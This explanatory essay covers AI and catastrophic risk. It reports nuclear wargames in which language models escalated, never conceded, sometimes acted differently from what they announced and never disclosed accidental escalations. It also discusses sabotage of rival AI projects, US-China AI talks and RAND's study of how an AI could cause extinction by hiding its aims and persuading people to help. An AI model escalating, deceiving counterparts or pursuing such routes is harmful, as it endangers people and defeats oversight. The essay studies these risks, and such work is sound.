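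Researchers can't test AI command in a real nuclear crisis, so they have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had three leading models play the heads of rival nuclear powers in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

### How the games worked

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country, Alpha, had 1,944 nuclear warheads but a fairly small army, while the other, Beta, had 347 warheads and a much larger army.

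Each turn had three steps:

1. The model assessed the crisis, its opponent's honesty and its own judgment.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Eleven ranged from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, and ten involved nuclear weapons. Each option had a score that the models couldn't see. A limited nuclear strike on a military target scored 450, a threat to destroy major cities 850, and an attack on the enemy's capital and population 1,000.

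The side with the higher score gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities counted for much less until either side had used a nuclear weapon. Any nuclear move also had a 5–15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, and only the side that made the move knew the escalation was unintended.

### What the models did

The table shows how often each model reached each level, as a share of the 14 times it played a country (its game against itself counts twice).

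| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear strike or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne's paper gives its headline figure of 95% in one passage as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and in another as the share in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to threats.

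The table allows a rough check. Its second row amounts to models reaching the level of a nuclear strike 32 of the 42 times they played a country. Each game had two countries, so at least 16 of the 21 games reached that level. GPT-5.2's game against itself did not, so at most 20 games (95%) did. A few of these games may have involved only threats, because a threat against cities ranks above a limited strike.

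All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical strikes and a final warning, and the accident rule turned each into all-out war.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow up. Accidents occurred in 18 games, and no model told its opponent that a move had been unintended, although the models were instructed to consider doing so.

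Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. Without one, it lost all four games against other models and reached the level of a nuclear strike only 17% of the time. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight and reached that level every time. In one game, the side with more territory after 15 turns would win the rights to rare minerals. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won with a nuclear strike. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline, partly because it expected GPT-5.2 to remain cautious.

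### How much a game can show

No one dies in these games, and the rules reward violence. A country that launches an all-out attack can win, because the outcome counts as mutual destruction only if both sides launch in the same turn. A real leader would expect the enemy to retaliate with its surviving missiles. The models also received the results of every turn, so they could learn that the more aggressive side usually gained ground.

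All three all-out wars happened in two scenarios whose instructions pushed the players towards nuclear weapons. In one, they were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". In the other, they were told that an enemy was plotting to overthrow the government and that "all options must be considered".

Payne acknowledges that this makes it hard to separate the effect of a deadline from that of a frightening story. But he reports that in early rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 chose restraint even when told that its survival depended on striking first, which suggests the deadline had some effect of its own.

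Payne says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that other scientists had not formally reviewed the paper. The games had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. No state is known to have given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons, and Payne says nobody is proposing it.

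The games show that a model's restraint in one situation is poor evidence of how it will behave in another. A government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises might have thought it too timid, and would have had no warning of how it behaved when time was running out.

### Earlier games and contrary results

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran a simpler wargame with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each run, one model played eight countries through a 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that every model escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a game. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback. The models rarely used nuclear weapons.

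In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario affected them strongly. But according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the game had no nuclear options. It therefore can't show whether experts would use nuclear weapons less readily than models.

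Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B, to test how easily a user could reduce its tendency to escalate. Making its answers less random cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about ways to de-escalate cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature.

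The result is encouraging for careful users. But if 50 words of instructions can more than halve a model's aggression, a different 50 might increase it, and the officials who write them may not notice.

Jensen and colleagues provide the strongest contrary evidence. They put 76 escalation scenarios to eight models, with different countries in the leading role, and asked every question five times. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 1.9% of its answers, and Claude never did. The models threatened nuclear force much more often, at rates of 8% to 22% depending on the model.

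This contradicts Payne less than it seems, because Jensen's team counted single decisions and Payne counted whole games. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be 1 − 0.981³¹, or about 45%. Payne's rate was still higher, probably because his rules rewarded escalation and each side reacted to the other's earlier moves.

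The wording of the question can also affect whether a model refuses to answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several of the nine models tested refused when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues report that some models in that study recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

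### How AI could contribute to a real nuclear war

AI is more likely to influence nuclear decisions than to make them. Agahi (2026) says in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that US early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, and that AI could improve how officials process, verify and present the information. But in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in using it for planning and intelligence analysis, as it has in Iran.

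One danger is biased advice. In tests by Jensen and colleagues, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real strategies, but the models' inconsistency is harder to excuse. For 24% of the escalation questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which an adviser who asked only once would not discover.

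Biased advice could also make a false alarm more convincing. Suppose a real attack begins on one day in a million, and a warning system never misses an attack but reports a false one on one day in 100,000. Only about one alarm in 11 would be real. But if an AI adviser had convinced the leader that the chance of an attack that day was one in 1,000, he would think an alarm was 99% likely to be real. Early-warning systems mistakenly reported attacks several times during the Cold War, and human judgment prevented a disaster, according to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*. AI might reduce the number of false alarms, but developers can't train it on real nuclear missile attacks, because there have never been any.

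AI could also leave leaders less time to question what they are told. If one country uses AI to plan attacks in minutes, its rivals may feel they have to respond just as fast. Automated analysis could instead give leaders more time to think, depending partly on whether governments use the minutes it saves to check the warning or to launch sooner. Payne's games are a small reason for concern about time pressure, since GPT-5.2 became most dangerous when it treated a turn as its last.

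Another possible cause of war is fear that AI will find hidden weapons. Countries keep missiles on trucks and submarines so that some will survive a surprise attack and can be used to strike back, which deters enemies from attacking. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss what would happen if future AI made the oceans transparent, so that submarines could be found.

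An enemy with a 95% chance of finding and destroying any particular weapon would have only a 0.6% chance of destroying all of 100 truck-mounted missiles (0.95¹⁰⁰), but an 81% chance of destroying all of four submarines (0.95⁴). These figures assume that each search succeeds or fails independently, but a breakthrough in detection might expose every submarine at once. A country that merely feared its weapons were exposed might launch earlier in a crisis or let lower-ranking officers decide to launch.

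A government might also automate a nuclear launch to make a threat more believable. The Soviet system Dead Hand partly automated retaliation, but according to Fakti.bg it could pass the authority to launch to a more junior officer, so it didn't necessarily remove people from the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that a state could also use automation for aggression, by invading a neighbour and announcing that a computer would launch nuclear weapons if anyone came to help.

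They tested the idea on more than 100 British MPs and more than 1,000 citizens. In the scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO with a nuclear strike if it intervened. When an automated system would carry out the threat, citizens were over 13% more likely to believe it, and MPs were about 9% more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. Most participants didn't change their minds, but even a moderate effect might tempt a government to build such a system or pretend to have one. A real system could launch by mistake after its owner had decided to back down.

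### What nuclear states have promised

In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some commitment of this kind by August 2026: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

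These promises mainly concern the final decision, but most of the dangers above come earlier. A president could have five minutes to decide, with one assessment written by AI and one recommended response, and still be the person who ordered the launch. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the general principle into operational safeguards. States could, for example, require a second warning from sensors that don't rely on the same software, or require tests showing how AI advisers' answers change when officials reword the question.

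Countries would find it hard to check whether others were following such rules. Inspectors can count missiles, but a state is unlikely to let foreigners examine the software in its command posts. Some safeguards would be worth adopting even without an agreement, because a country that launches because of a false alarm is likely to be destroyed in return.

### The six questions

Heads of state, and the officers and analysts who prepare their choices, could start a nuclear war without wanting one. They may fear a first strike, the loss of their own weapons or a humiliating defeat, and some might start a war to stop a rival's AI project.

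AI speeds up nuclear crises, gives advice that may be biased in ways nobody has noticed, makes hidden weapons easier to detect and lets leaders make threats they can't take back. For any of this to end in nuclear war, officials would have to trust a wrong assessment, other sensors would have to fail to reveal the error or make the same one, and everyone with the power to stop the launch would have to let it proceed. Fear of retaliation would also have to fail to deter the launch, as it might if leaders believed that an attack had already begun.

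A war between the largest nuclear powers would do damage far beyond their borders, but it would not necessarily cause extinction or a permanent collapse, even if an AI helped start it.

An AI much less capable than people could contribute to a war because it isn't good enough for the job. For example, an image classifier might mistake a harmless rocket for a missile, or a language model might give a different answer each time it is asked the same question. More capable AI might make fewer mistakes, but leaders would probably question it less.

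## The proposal to deter rivals by threatening their AI projects

The countries in Payne's games fought over things like territory and minerals. Real governments might also fight over AI. If leaders believed a rival was about to build superintelligence and would then dominate them forever, they might attack while they still could.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to reason this way, and want to use the threat of attack to discourage everyone from racing. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

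### Why states might sabotage each other's AI

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain the reasoning. If only one country had superhuman AI scientists, it could invent weapons faster than other countries could respond, perhaps including a missile defence that made their nuclear weapons useless. That country might promise to use the AI peacefully, but Russia, for example, would hardly trust such a promise from the United States.

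They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research needed to build better AI. That could turn one country's lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. It could also produce an AI that nobody controls, so even the country's allies would have reason to be alarmed.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states to sabotage any rival that comes close to dominance through AI. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The measures form a ladder:

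1. Spying on the rival's AI projects.
2. Covert sabotage, for example by an insider who tampers with the training of a model.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on data centres.

States would explain this ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistook a minor act of sabotage for the start of a war. They would also build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer civilians, and eventually let other countries inspect them.

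The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will start a nuclear war if the other can always retaliate. But nuclear deterrence lets a country keep its weapons as long as it doesn't use them, whereas under MAIM a state attacks before its rival has done anything violent. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

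### When an attack looks worthwhile

Suppose a government believes there is a 20% chance that a rival's AI project will lead to the government's permanent subjection, which it values as a loss of 100. If it waits, its expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20. A war that is certain to stop the project, at a loss of 15, then looks worthwhile, even though the subjection would probably never have happened.

More generally, let *p* be the chance of subjection, *L* the loss from it, *c* the cost of the war and *s* the chance that the attack works. Let *r* be the chance of nuclear retaliation and *N* the loss from that. Attacking looks better than waiting when

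*c* + *rN* < *spL*.

The table shows how the result changes. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Expected loss without attacking now | Expected loss from attacking now |
|---|---|---|
| The attack is certain to work | 20 | 15 |
| The attack works only half the time | 20 | 25 |
| The attack works, but has a 10% chance of causing a nuclear war that costs 100 | 20 | 25 |
| The government can wait for proof and still attack in time | 3 | 15 |
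| Both sides agree to slow down, with good inspections | 8 | 15 |
| Both sides agree to slow down, but could easily cheat | 18 | 15 |

In the fourth row, the government fights only if the threat is real, which happens one time in five (0.2 × 15 = 3). In the last two rows, each side loses 3 in benefits by slowing down. Good inspections cut the chance of subjection to 5%, but without them the government still estimates it at 15%, and war again looks like the better choice.

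A chance of retaliation above 5% reverses the case for attacking a nuclear-armed rival. But this result depends heavily on how bad leaders think subjection would be. If they valued it as a loss of 1,000, they would attack over a 3% chance of it, even with a 10% risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

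The calculation also includes only the government's own losses. A war that is a loss of 15 for a ruling party might be a far greater loss for everyone else, and the end of that party's power might be no great loss to the people it rules.

### Whether rivals could see the danger and agree on a line

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would often misjudge each other's progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less than its American rivals. A breakthrough might also happen too fast for spies to report, or at a laboratory they weren't watching. Spying to monitor a project also looks much like spying to steal from it, so it could raise tensions.

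These problems could lead to two opposite mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, take this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might not notice a real breakthrough until it was too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that inspections would improve visibility. That is true, but states that attack based on what they see need better information than states that leave each other alone. In the table, waiting for proof is worthwhile only because the proof arrives in time.

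Even a state with good information would need to know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which is obviously worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge number of AIs designing the next generation by themselves would clearly cross a line. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test where that threshold lies.

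MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says the plan assumes a level of AI progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time. Its author, David Abecassis, argues that a recursion might last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that it would last months or years according to most projections.

The proposed line may also be hard to see because companies are automating their research gradually. A foreign government would have to know how much human researchers still contributed inside a company, and satellite images or even stolen documents might not show the difference between 95% and 100% automation.

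### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are currently easy targets. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Wildeford and Delaney are less sure, because the owners could rebuild a data centre, move the training elsewhere or spread it over many sites.

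In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A worried government would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The attacks disrupted ordinary cloud services. They show that data centres are vulnerable, but not that a strike could stop an AI project. Also, neither the United Arab Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons.

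The threat of an attack may not deter a rival, even if the attack would work. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so a threatened state might as well carry on and hope that the attack never comes.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the rival keeps racing. The rival has to spend money on defences, which slows it down, and it has a reason to avoid the riskiest methods. If it ignores every warning, the others learn that its intentions are hostile and can consider "sober next steps". But if the rival keeps racing, the threat has failed as a deterrent, even though it may be useful for slowing the rival and then justifying an attack.

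The threat also has to be believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and if American leaders knew this, they could ignore China's threats.

### Whether the threat would cause the war

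Arnold describes how each side could come to fear that the other will attack out of fear. If a government thinks its rival will attack as soon as the rival suspects a breakthrough, it has a reason to attack first. Suppose the chance of subjection is only 5%, an expected loss of 5, but the government sees a 40% chance that the rival will strike first and do damage of 30. Waiting then has an expected loss of 5 + 12 = 17, so a war with a loss of 15 looks worthwhile again, mainly because the government fears being attacked.

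Hendrycks and Khoja say critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Rehman and his colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja think those words better describe a bid for total dominance than an effort to stop one. They also expect deterrence to lead to cooperation, because it would give states the strong reason they need to accept inspections.

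They are probably right that governments would consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed it. But they also expect people to become more accepting of attacks on AI projects, and seem to welcome this. Wildeford and Delaney note that most people now regard AI training as legitimate and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous. If that changed, a government could also more easily attack because of a false alarm, or use AI as an excuse for a war it wanted anyway.

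There are other ways to reduce the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Time* in 2023 that countries should first agree to stop developing the most advanced AI, and then be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. That could still start a war, but everyone would know the rule beforehand. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, but by making the American AI industry harder to disrupt, which is nearly the opposite of keeping it open to sabotage.

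### How likely a war over AI is

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a country that races to superintelligence risks losing the race, starting a war, or losing control of the AI it builds. Some people want the United States to race so that it can use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and his colleagues reply that this assumes both that China won't attack first and that an American government with a lead would use it that way.

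They give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, at least until they have concrete evidence of it. They may also doubt that an attack would end the rival's programme. It is hard to imagine either the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed country over something that looks as harmless as training a computer program. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the idea of preventive strikes over superintelligence as an example of hype about military AI.

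However, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it were obvious that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A war partly about AI could also start in Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, even if neither side bombed a data centre.

The race may be less real than many Americans believe. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Neither country shows the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and the United States has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. But China might start racing if it became convinced that the United States was. The 20% in the example above therefore depends partly on how the two governments talk about each other.

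Countries that aren't in the race might be more dangerous than those that are. Hendrycks and Khoja mention that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leading countries' AI projects or stealing their models.

### De Garis's war over whether to build

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains, predicted a different war over AI in his 2005 book *The Artilect War*. "Artilect" is his word for a machine with godlike intelligence. He expected humanity to split into Cosmists, who want to build such machines, and Terrans, who refuse because the machines might exterminate people. The Terrans would have to strike before the machines became too powerful, and the Cosmists would expect this and arm themselves. He thought such a war, fought with late twenty-first-century weapons, would kill billions of people.

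The Terrans reason like a state considering a preventive attack. But rival states may both want superintelligence and fear only that the other will get it first, so an agreement to slow down or share it could satisfy both. No such agreement would satisfy both Cosmists and Terrans, because their aims conflict. They would also live in the same countries, so neither side could easily threaten the other's territory.

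De Garis's death toll is weakly supported because he largely extrapolated it from the rising death tolls of past wars. Opponents of superintelligence now mostly use petitions, lawsuits and elections. Yudkowsky's proposal comes closer to de Garis's war, since it would have governments use force against anyone who insisted on building superintelligence. But the governments would be enforcing a treaty and trying to prevent the kind of arms build-up de Garis expected.

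### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry, according to 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*. They cooperated little over the next two years, apart from a promise later in 2024 about human control of nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to start a regular dialogue, TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported.

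When Xi visited Washington in late September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. China confirmed the channel. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, it said it respected the American wording but kept calling the technology artificial intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

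According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and didn't specify which incidents would count or what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The former US official Chris McGuire thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on.

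The next round of talks was due in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the United States and China had begun the dialogue and were establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

A working communication channel could prevent one kind of accidental war. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese data centre without orders, China might mistake this for an open cyberattack, the third rung of the ladder. A prompt call might persuade China that nobody had intended it, although a government that had ordered the attack would say the same.

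The dialogue doesn't limit what either country may build, so it isn't the credible agreement in the table. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes what such an agreement might require. The plan comes from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, and its designers assumed that each side would cheat if it could. Under the plan, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that both could inspect. The designers estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage with the other 1.5%.

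If those estimates are right, even a dishonest rival would pose little danger for years. But the necessary monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop, and better algorithms would gradually make the hidden chips more useful. Arms control agreements can also collapse for unrelated reasons. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026, after Russia suspended it over tensions about Ukraine.

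### The six questions

The governments of the leading AI powers would probably be the ones to start a war over AI, though a weaker nuclear power that had fallen behind might have more reason to. Their motive would mainly be fear of permanent subjection, so even a leader who only wanted to keep what he had could start such a war, which isn't true of most coups.

Waiting seems dangerous in an AI race because the winner's advantage might be permanent and outsiders can't easily follow the progress. This fear would lead to a major war only if leaders believed that an attack could work and that the other side wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons, or if they cared so much about avoiding subjection that they attacked anyway. Inspections, warnings and disbelief in superintelligence would also all have to fail to restrain them.

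A nuclear war over AI, like any other nuclear war, wouldn't necessarily be an existential catastrophe, but it could lead to one indirectly. A state that destroyed every rival's AI project and kept its own might be able to rule the world permanently. Fear of attack might also lead governments to hide and rush their projects, and one government might lose control of the AI it built.

Leaders could start the war because they believed a rival's AI was about to become superintelligent, even if they were wrong and the AI was not very capable.

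## A study of whether AI could cause human extinction

A nuclear war over AI could kill billions of people and still leave survivors. In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on Cold War nuclear strategy, looked for ways AI could kill everyone. Their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that this would be very hard but perhaps not impossible.

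Most estimates of the risk are personal judgments. Michael Vermeer, who led the RAND study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0 to 10%. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Vermeer's team doubted that such estimates were much use to policymakers, and tried to work out how AI could cause extinction.

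### What RAND's team did

Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they counted a scenario only if nobody survived.

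The findings differ for each hazard, as the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* show.

| Route | Finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | Too few weapons for such a scattered population |
| Engineered disease | Extinction can't be ruled out, but its likelihood is unknown | Communities that isolate themselves |
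| Deliberate heating | A true extinction threat, but AI's role is unclear | Making a vast amount of gas without being stopped |

The team acknowledged that the heating scenario might disprove their hypothesis. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis easy to defend, since a disease that only might kill everyone doesn't contradict it. So the risk could be serious even if the hypothesis is true.

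Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

A human attacker would supply the objective, and a head of state would already control some of the physical systems. But human attackers would also struggle to meet the last requirement. If most people died, power stations and data centres would probably stop, and someone or something would still have to find the survivors.

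### Why killing nearly everyone is not enough

A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. If deaths were spread evenly, a city of ten million would have about a thousand survivors, so not all survivors would be alone.

Suppose a disease reaches a share *r* of the world's *N* people and kills a share *k* of those it reaches. The number of survivors is

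*N*(1 − *rk*).

In a population of 8.2 billion, a disease that killed everyone it reached but missed one person in a thousand would leave 8.2 million alive. To leave fewer than 4,000, both *r* and *k* would have to be above 99.99995%.

Such figures are hard to reach because the last 1% of people could be much harder to kill than the rest. Some people live on remote islands or in places that few outsiders visit. Others have enough stored food to stay away from strangers for months. Some may be naturally resistant, or become immune after a mild infection. A disease that spreads only between people also runs out of people to infect as the population shrinks.

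Survival doesn't guarantee recovery, though. RAND's report warns that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. It also says a capable attacker might combine several methods, so no single one would have to kill everybody. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from an irreversible collapse, in which people survive but permanently lose the ability to rebuild. Such a collapse would also be an existential catastrophe, but RAND's team counted only complete extinction.

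### The dispute over nuclear winter

Vermeer says that even an AI able to launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely fail to cause extinction, because there are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or contaminate all usable farmland.

The larger danger is nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities could rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. Scientists disagree about how severe this would be. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. But in 2018, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cool the climate for long. Alan Robock and other climate scientists objected that the simulated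 target area contained too little fuel.

The dispute is therefore mainly about how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise. The answer greatly affects how many people would starve, but it matters less for extinction, since Xia's estimate could still leave around three billion people alive. Vermeer says that even if an AI aimed every warhead at the places with the most fuel, there would be less smoke than there was ash from the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

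Edward Geist of RAND thinks today's nuclear weapons probably couldn't cause extinction but that a state could build an arsenal that might, according to The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*. Nielsen thinks existing weapons could plausibly threaten extinction through the combined effects of immediate deaths, nuclear winter and the collapse of infrastructure, though he accepts that this is debated.

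The RAND report concludes only that "a single nuclear winter" is unlikely to cause extinction. Survivors, with no hospitals and little food, might then face a pandemic or a second war. But the same collapse would make a second war harder to fight, so later disasters wouldn't necessarily be as large as the first.

### Engineered disease and mirror bacteria

Vermeer's team took disease more seriously. They thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could help spread it around the world quickly. But people who heard about the disease would isolate themselves, and the attacker would have to reach them too to cause extinction.

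RAND's team therefore thought an AI would need capable robots, or people to help it. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that an AI could hire or persuade people to do the work. That is plausible at the start of an attack, but much less so once most people are dead, because money would be worth little and survivors would have good reason to distrust strangers. A commenter on the article thought existing drones might be good enough to spread a disease. Drones would still need electricity, repairs and some way of finding people who are hiding.

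Mirror bacteria, one of Nielsen's candidates for a "recipe for ruin", might avoid some of these limits. Nielsen reports that some scientists think these hypothetical organisms could spread unchecked and cause the extinction of many species. An organism that could multiply in the environment would not need infected people to carry it to a remote village. It might also harm the plants and animals that survivors eat, so avoiding strangers might not be enough to protect a community.

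If that is right, nobody would have to hunt down the last survivors, and the danger would continue even if the attacker's AI stopped working. But no one has made mirror bacteria, so the claim that they could overwhelm the living world is a prediction. People might also find defences, especially if they had capable AI themselves. Some researchers have decided to give up work on such organisms, which makes an accident less likely but wouldn't stop a determined attacker who could do the research without them.

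### Deliberate heating

Vermeer thinks ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, even if AI made it faster, because people could move as far as the poles if necessary. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer's team estimated that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the weight of plastic the world produces each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

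Like mirror bacteria, the gases would keep doing harm without further human action. An attacker would not have to find every survivor, because eventually nowhere would be habitable. This probably makes heating the clearest of RAND's three routes to literal extinction.

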